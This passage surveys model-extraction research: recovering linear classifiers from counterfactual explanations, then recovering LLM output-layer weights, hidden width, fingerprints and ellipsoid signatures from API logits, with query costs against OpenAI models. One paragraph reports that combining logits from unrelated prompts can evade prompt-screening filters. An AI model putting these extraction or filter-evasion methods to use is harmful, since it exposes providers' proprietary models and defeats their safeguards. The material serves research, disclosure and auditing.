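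An exact counterfactual lies on the boundary, so a borrower who follows the advice but earns slightly less than planned may be refused again. A robust counterfactual leaves a margin, so that every input within distance ρ of it gets the new decision. With Euclidean distance and ρ = 0.1, the example model's robust counterfactual for the origin is (0.468, −0.234, 0.117). This is still proportional to w, and an attacker who knows ρ can step back 0.1 towards the origin to find the boundary.

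According to Otto and colleagues, an attacker can recover the model from one robust counterfactual and one label query if the distance is differentiable, and from d + 1 of each otherwise. The attacker uses the labels to determine whether to add or subtract the margin in each equation. Otto and colleagues regard the need for label queries as an additional layer of privacy, but a service that explains a decision normally states the decision too.

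The attacker may not need to know the margin. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed submitting the counterfactual as a new query to get a second counterfactual. If the service overshoots the boundary by the same distance both times, the midpoint of the two answers lies on the boundary. Suppose the service searches until the new class has a probability of 0.6. For the origin it returns (0.535, −0.268, 0.134), and for that point it returns (0.227, −0.113, 0.057). The midpoint is (0.381, −0.190, 0.095), which is the exact counterfactual.

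Wang and colleagues mention a countermeasure in which the owner refuses to explain favourable decisions. The attacker would then know the direction of w but not the boundary's position, which they could find with one line search.

### When the explanation is less than perfect

The one-query attack depends on the service finding the nearest boundary point. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems often use heuristics that don't find it. A boundary point 1 per cent farther away than the nearest one can be 8 degrees off the direction of w, and one 10 per cent farther away can be 25 degrees off. But any point on the boundary gives a valid equation, so an attacker who distrusts the direction can collect d counterfactuals and solve for the weights as in the ℓ1 case. This also works if the attacker doesn't know which distance the service uses.

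Rounding matters less if the attacker starts far from the boundary. Rounded to two decimals, the counterfactual of the origin is (0.38, −0.19, 0.10), which makes the recovered third weight about 5 per cent too large relative to the second. If the attacker starts from (−100, 0, 0) instead, the counterfactual changes the coordinates by 76.57, −38.29 and 19.14, and this error falls below 0.1 per cent.

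Some features, such as an applicant's age, can't be changed at will, so a lender shouldn't advise changing them. Otto and colleagues leave such restrictions to future work. These restrictions make a linear model only slightly harder to recover if the attacker can enter different values for the fixed features. Suppose the service never changes x₃. Given the origin, it returns (0.4, −0.2, 0), so the first two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. If we take them to be 2 and −1, the bias must be −1. Given (0, 0, 1), it returns (0.2, −0.1, 1), which is on the boundary only if w₃ = 0.5. Each fixed feature therefore takes one more query.

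Yes/no features are a greater obstacle, as they were for line searches. The nearest input with the opposite label shows which changes are enough to flip the decision, but it usually isn't on the boundary, so it doesn't give an equation.

### Experiments on other models

Most experiments with counterfactuals have targeted models that have no such shortcut. Aïvodji and colleagues attacked neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default, training copies on both the queried inputs and their counterfactuals. When the attacker knew the distribution of the training data, the copies agreed with the originals about 90 per cent of the time or more after 250 queries, and 93 to 98 per cent after 1,000. On the income data, a copy trained on 8,059 labels without explanations reached only 81 per cent. An attacker who knew nothing about the data distribution reached about 85 per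 cent with 1,000 counterfactual queries.

Training a copy this way wastes some of the information, because the copy's boundary tends to settle midway between the input and its counterfactual, although the true boundary runs close to the counterfactual. Wang and colleagues, who observed this, instead trained on each counterfactual and its own counterfactual, which lie at similar distances on either side of the true boundary. On five data sets, all with neural networks as targets, this gave the best agreement when queries were scarce, and the advantage faded as queries became plentiful. On the real data sets, Euclidean counterfactuals were also more useful to the attacker than ℓ1 counterfactuals when there were few queries, in line with the theory for linear models.

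Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by their published figures, because the studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and count queries differently. A single request for an explanation can trigger many model evaluations inside the service. In one result they collect, *AUTOLYCUS* used explanations to choose its queries and closely copied a logistic regression for breast cancer with 100 queries. *AUTOLYCUS* has to work on several types of model, so it doesn't use the formulas that make linear models easy to solve.

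### Secrecy and scrutiny

Milli and colleagues accept that a company can have valid reasons to keep its model secret, but secrecy is a large part of why people want explanations. Both a person refused a loan and an auditor acting for the public have an interest in knowing whether the lender's model treats applicants fairly.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who can query a model but can't inspect it, and who wants to know whether a particular feature can affect the decision, such as a home postcode that might stand in for race. In a linear classifier with real-valued features, a feature can affect the decision only if its weight isn't zero. The auditor can test this by asking for one Euclidean counterfactual and checking whether the postcode feature changed, instead of making the many label queries needed to learn the classifier.

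The answer the auditor needs also reveals all the other weights, up to scale. Using a different distance to protect those weights would defeat the audit. For example, the ℓ1 counterfactual of the origin leaves x₂ unchanged even though its weight is −1, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the weight is zero.

Other explanations reveal less and help auditors less. One example is an anchor, a box around an input in which all or most points have the same label as the input. Yadav and colleagues show that the least informative anchors save the auditor no queries over labels alone. With typical anchors on census data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries.

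All of this assumes that the model's owner answers honestly. If the owner answers every question from a different, fairer model, no query can expose the deception, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can sample inputs that are closer to the original input than the supposed counterfactual is. If any of them gets the counterfactual's label, the explanation is wrong.

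Explanations of a linear model are simpler to check, because a Euclidean counterfactual and a label imply a complete classifier. The auditor can compare that classifier's predictions with the service's labels on any inputs. This isn't possible for models in general. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that an auditor who sees only individual decisions and explanations can't verify the explanations of typical high-dimensional models, because each explanation applies only in a very small region around its input. An explanation of a linear model applies everywhere, so it is easy to check, but it also reveals a model the owner may want to keep secret.

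Owners have few good ways to limit the damage. Query limits don't stop an attack that needs only one query, and making the explanations less accurate harms applicants. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes marking the explanations instead of degrading them. Watermarks can help an owner recognise a copy offered to the public, but Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks in general don't work against people who use a copy privately. A linear copy also has only d + 1 parameters, so a mark is unlikely to survive if the attacker calculates them accurately.

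Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that would let an owner prove that the postcode has zero weight without revealing the other weights, but they leave the design to future work. Such a proof would satisfy the auditor but wouldn't tell a rejected applicant what to change. The lender could give applicants ℓ1 counterfactuals, which are easy to follow because they usually change only one feature. Each applicant would learn one point on the boundary, but d applicants who compared their counterfactuals could probably still work out the whole model.

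## The linear output layer of large language models, 2024 to 2026

A large language model as a whole is far from linear, but its last step is a softmax regression. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Many non-linear layers first turn the prompt into a hidden vector g of h numbers. A matrix W then turns this vector into one total for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts the totals into probabilities. Researchers call the totals logits:

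logits = W g.

Each row of W holds one token's weights, so the tokens are the classes and the hidden numbers are the features. The number h is the model's width. Meta's first LLaMA models have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

In the earlier attacks on softmax regression, the attacker chose the features or could compute them. An attacker querying a language model chooses only the prompt. The layers that turn the prompt into a hidden vector are secret, so the attacker knows neither the output matrix W nor the function g that these layers compute. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can still recover W up to a change of coordinates, because the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the hidden vector.

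### Finding the width and the weights

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. The attacker sends three prompts, whose hidden vectors are (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1), and sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Owner's weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
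| C | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 |
| D | (−2, 0) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| E | (0, −2) | −1.6 | 1.6 | −2 |

Subtracting the second prompt's logits from the first's and multiplying by 0.625 gives the third prompt's logits. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, because its hidden vector is a mixture of the first two hidden vectors. The rank is the largest number of lists that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is two, which equals the width of the hidden vectors, so the attacker has found the width without seeing a hidden vector.

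Services return probabilities instead of logits. As in any softmax model, the logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes. The attacker can remove this constant by subtracting each list's average logarithm from every entry in the list. In the example, each prompt's logits add up to zero, so this gives exactly the numbers in the table.

When answers are rounded, no list is a perfect mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues use a singular value decomposition. This breaks the table of logits into perpendicular patterns and gives each one a singular value, which measures how much it contributes. For the three lists above, the singular values are 3.72, 2.04 and 0. Rounding would make the last one small instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop from one value to the next. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with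 a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough to reveal this drop.

The same calculation recovers the weights. In the example, the attacker could use the first two lists as weights, giving A the weights (0.6, 0.6), B (0.8, −0.8) and so on. These are the owner's weights W multiplied by an unknown matrix G, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The decomposition also gives W multiplied by some invertible matrix, but it uses all the lists, which reduces the effect of rounding.

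More prompts cannot fully remove this ambiguity. If the owner replaced W with W G and changed the earlier layers to produce G⁻¹g, the changes would cancel and every answer would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues prove that common model designs allow such changes, although the design limits the choice of G.

A possible exception arises because providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and perhaps only one version of W fits the permitted values. Lowd and Meek similarly used limits on the length of the numbers to recover exact weights, but here finding the right version is NP-hard in general.

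Recovering W doesn't give the attacker a working copy of the model. To predict the next token after a new prompt, they would need the prompt's hidden vector, which only the secret layers can compute. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries, or 2 per cent of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers before it. The width, however, often indicates the size of the whole model.

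### Tests on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models, where they could compare the results with the true weights. They chose the matrix G that gave the best match, then measured the root mean square error in W.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
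| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Random weights would have had an error of about 0.02. GPT-2 Small was the only model whose estimated width was off by more than one. At its normal numerical precision, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions, and the remaining directions appear only at higher precision.

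The commercial services returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. By combining these features over many queries, Carlini and colleagues could assemble complete lists of token probabilities. Finding the width of OpenAI's smallest model this way took up to two million queries, but they were very short and cheap.

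| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, with errors of at most 0.0007, and then deleted the data. For the other three models, they estimated the cost of recovering W but did not do it, to protect the weights.

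Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Model owners can also disguise the width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding small random contributions in extra directions. Storing the weights less precisely did not hide the width, which was just as easy to recover from LLaMA 7B with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

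### The output layer as a fingerprint

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They used nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities to estimate that the width of a later GPT-3.5 model was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers would have inflated the estimate. They then inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. Both inferences are uncertain, because some widths are not powers of two (OpenAI confirmed that the width of babbage-002 is 1,536) and models of the same width can differ in size.

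Finlayson and colleagues focused more on what customers could do with the output layer. In the five-token model, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, D's is −2 times A's, and E's is −2 times B's. A customer who has worked out these relations can calculate the other three logits from A's and B's. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a customer would need only about one logit in 24 to calculate the rest.

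These relations also identify the model, because a list of logits that doesn't satisfy them can't have come from it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on successive saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and could tell which version had produced a given list. A customer could use this to monitor a service for unannounced changes. If the answers change but the relations stay the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the relations change too, W has changed. An auditor could also check whether a company is selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, though slight retraining might be enough to avoid detection.

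This fingerprint is easy to forge. Anyone who knows the relations in the example can make up the list (3, 5, 8, −6, −10), which satisfies all of them.

### The ellipsoid

The forged list also fails a test based on the hidden vector's length. Nearly all modern language models normalise the hidden vector just before the output layer, which fixes its length. If we set that length to 1, the possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere, or on a circle when h is two. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits must lie on its surface. In the five-token model, A's and B's logits are the two hidden numbers, so their squares must add up to 1, but in the forged list they add up to 34.

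The ellipsoid also tells the attacker more about W. In the example, each list of logits is u₁ times the first list plus u₂ times the second. The three prompts have (u₁, u₂) equal to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.625, −0.625), and the only ellipse centred on zero that passes through these points is

u₁² − 0.56u₁u₂ + u₂² = 1.

The attacker can change coordinates to turn this ellipse into a circle of radius 1 and adjust the recovered weights to match. The weight vectors then have the correct lengths and angles between them. For example, A's and B's vectors both have length 1 and are perpendicular, as in the owner's model. Only a rotation or reflection of the whole set remains unknown.

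Further queries can't determine the rotation, because the owner could rotate every hidden vector and adjust the weights on either side without changing any output. For a width of 4,096, fitting the ellipsoid reduces the number of undetermined values from 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

Carlini and colleagues described this method and tried it on a model with 14 million parameters, but considered it too expensive for large models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates the cost using OpenAI's prices in September 2025. Finding the relations takes about h lists, while fitting the ellipsoid takes about h²/2.

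| Model | Width | Lists needed | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The calculation is an even bigger obstacle, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width. Doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues fitted ellipsoids with up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. Extrapolating from those times, they estimated that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that this is only a rough guide.

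Since the ellipsoid is hard to find but easy to check, they propose using it as a signature. A provider could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could test whether a disputed list of probabilities came from the model. In experiments with four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, they altered each model's outputs to satisfy the linear relations of the others. The altered outputs were still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 7B from a version saved shortly before training ended.

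Someone could misuse the signature by collecting genuine lists and arranging them to support a text the model never wrote. A provider can also erase the signature by changing the model or its outputs. The signature's security depends on nobody finding a faster way to generate points on an unknown ellipsoid, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that it falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee.

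### The layer beneath

An attacker who has W up to a rotation also has every hidden vector up to the same rotation. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) used small artificial models to study what an attacker can learn from these vectors about the layer before the last one.

In one model, the hidden vectors had 64 numbers but depended on only eight underlying ones, and a non-linear layer made the vectors lie on a curved surface. The singular values suggested a width of 40, since a curved surface can span more dimensions than it has, just as a one-dimensional circle spans a plane. Khilar found seven or eight dimensions by examining small patches of the surface, which are nearly flat. An attacker can therefore detect a bottleneck in an earlier layer, even though the basic attack indicates an ordinary 40-dimensional output layer.

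The weights of that earlier layer were much harder to determine. Its inputs covered only eight of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix could change without affecting any output. Khilar could also add two units whose effects cancelled, so even the layer's size was impossible to determine.

Khilar concludes that this is why the attack stops at one layer. But someone who only wants a copy that gives the same answers doesn't need the weights that never affect an output. The copy would still have to reproduce the non-linear behaviour of the earlier layers, and Khilar's examples don't show whether that is possible. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit applies to realistic models.

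On the same models, noise protected the weights better than the width. The attack found the correct width of 64 even when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise.

### Linear structure in longer texts

The output layer limits the rank of a model's predictions for the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in longer texts by building tables with a row for each prompt and a column for each combination of a continuation and a token that might follow it. Each entry was the model's logit for that token after the prompt and continuation. In a range of open models, tables of much lower rank approximated these closely, about as well for large tables as for small ones. The architecture of the output layer doesn't explain this pattern, which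 appeared only after training had begun.

A model's answers to one prompt are therefore roughly a mixture of its answers to others. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a prompt without sending it to the model, by sending only unrelated or nonsensical prompts and combining the answers. The continuations were coherent, and the researchers note that someone could use the method to get around filters that screen prompts.

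A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that this structure can make a whole model learnable. If a low-rank table approximates a model's logits well enough, an algorithm that can query the logits learns a close copy of the model in polynomial time. Samples of the model's text wouldn't be enough, because even models of rank two can encode a problem that researchers believe is infeasible to learn from samples.

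Real models don't yet meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink as a high power of the rank, but in tests on a model with a billion parameters, the error shrank only as the rank to the power 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn from a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as one about an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

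### Which services still return token probabilities

These methods mostly rely on token probabilities, which the main commercial services now restrict. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, customers can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove such requests unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, though some requests caused server errors.

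Google has gone further and stopped returning log-probabilities for its newer Gemini models. It had introduced them on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working for two Gemini 3 models. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault, and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

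The attack on the output layer can still work when the provider withholds probabilities, but it needs more queries. Carlini and colleagues also recovered logits from the model's chosen tokens alone, provided customers could still adjust the logits. Their best method needed about 15 times as many queries per logit as the one that used probabilities. The restrictions also affect auditors. Checking a model's ellipsoid requires the logits of at least h tokens, thousands for a large model, but OpenAI returns at most 20 at a time.
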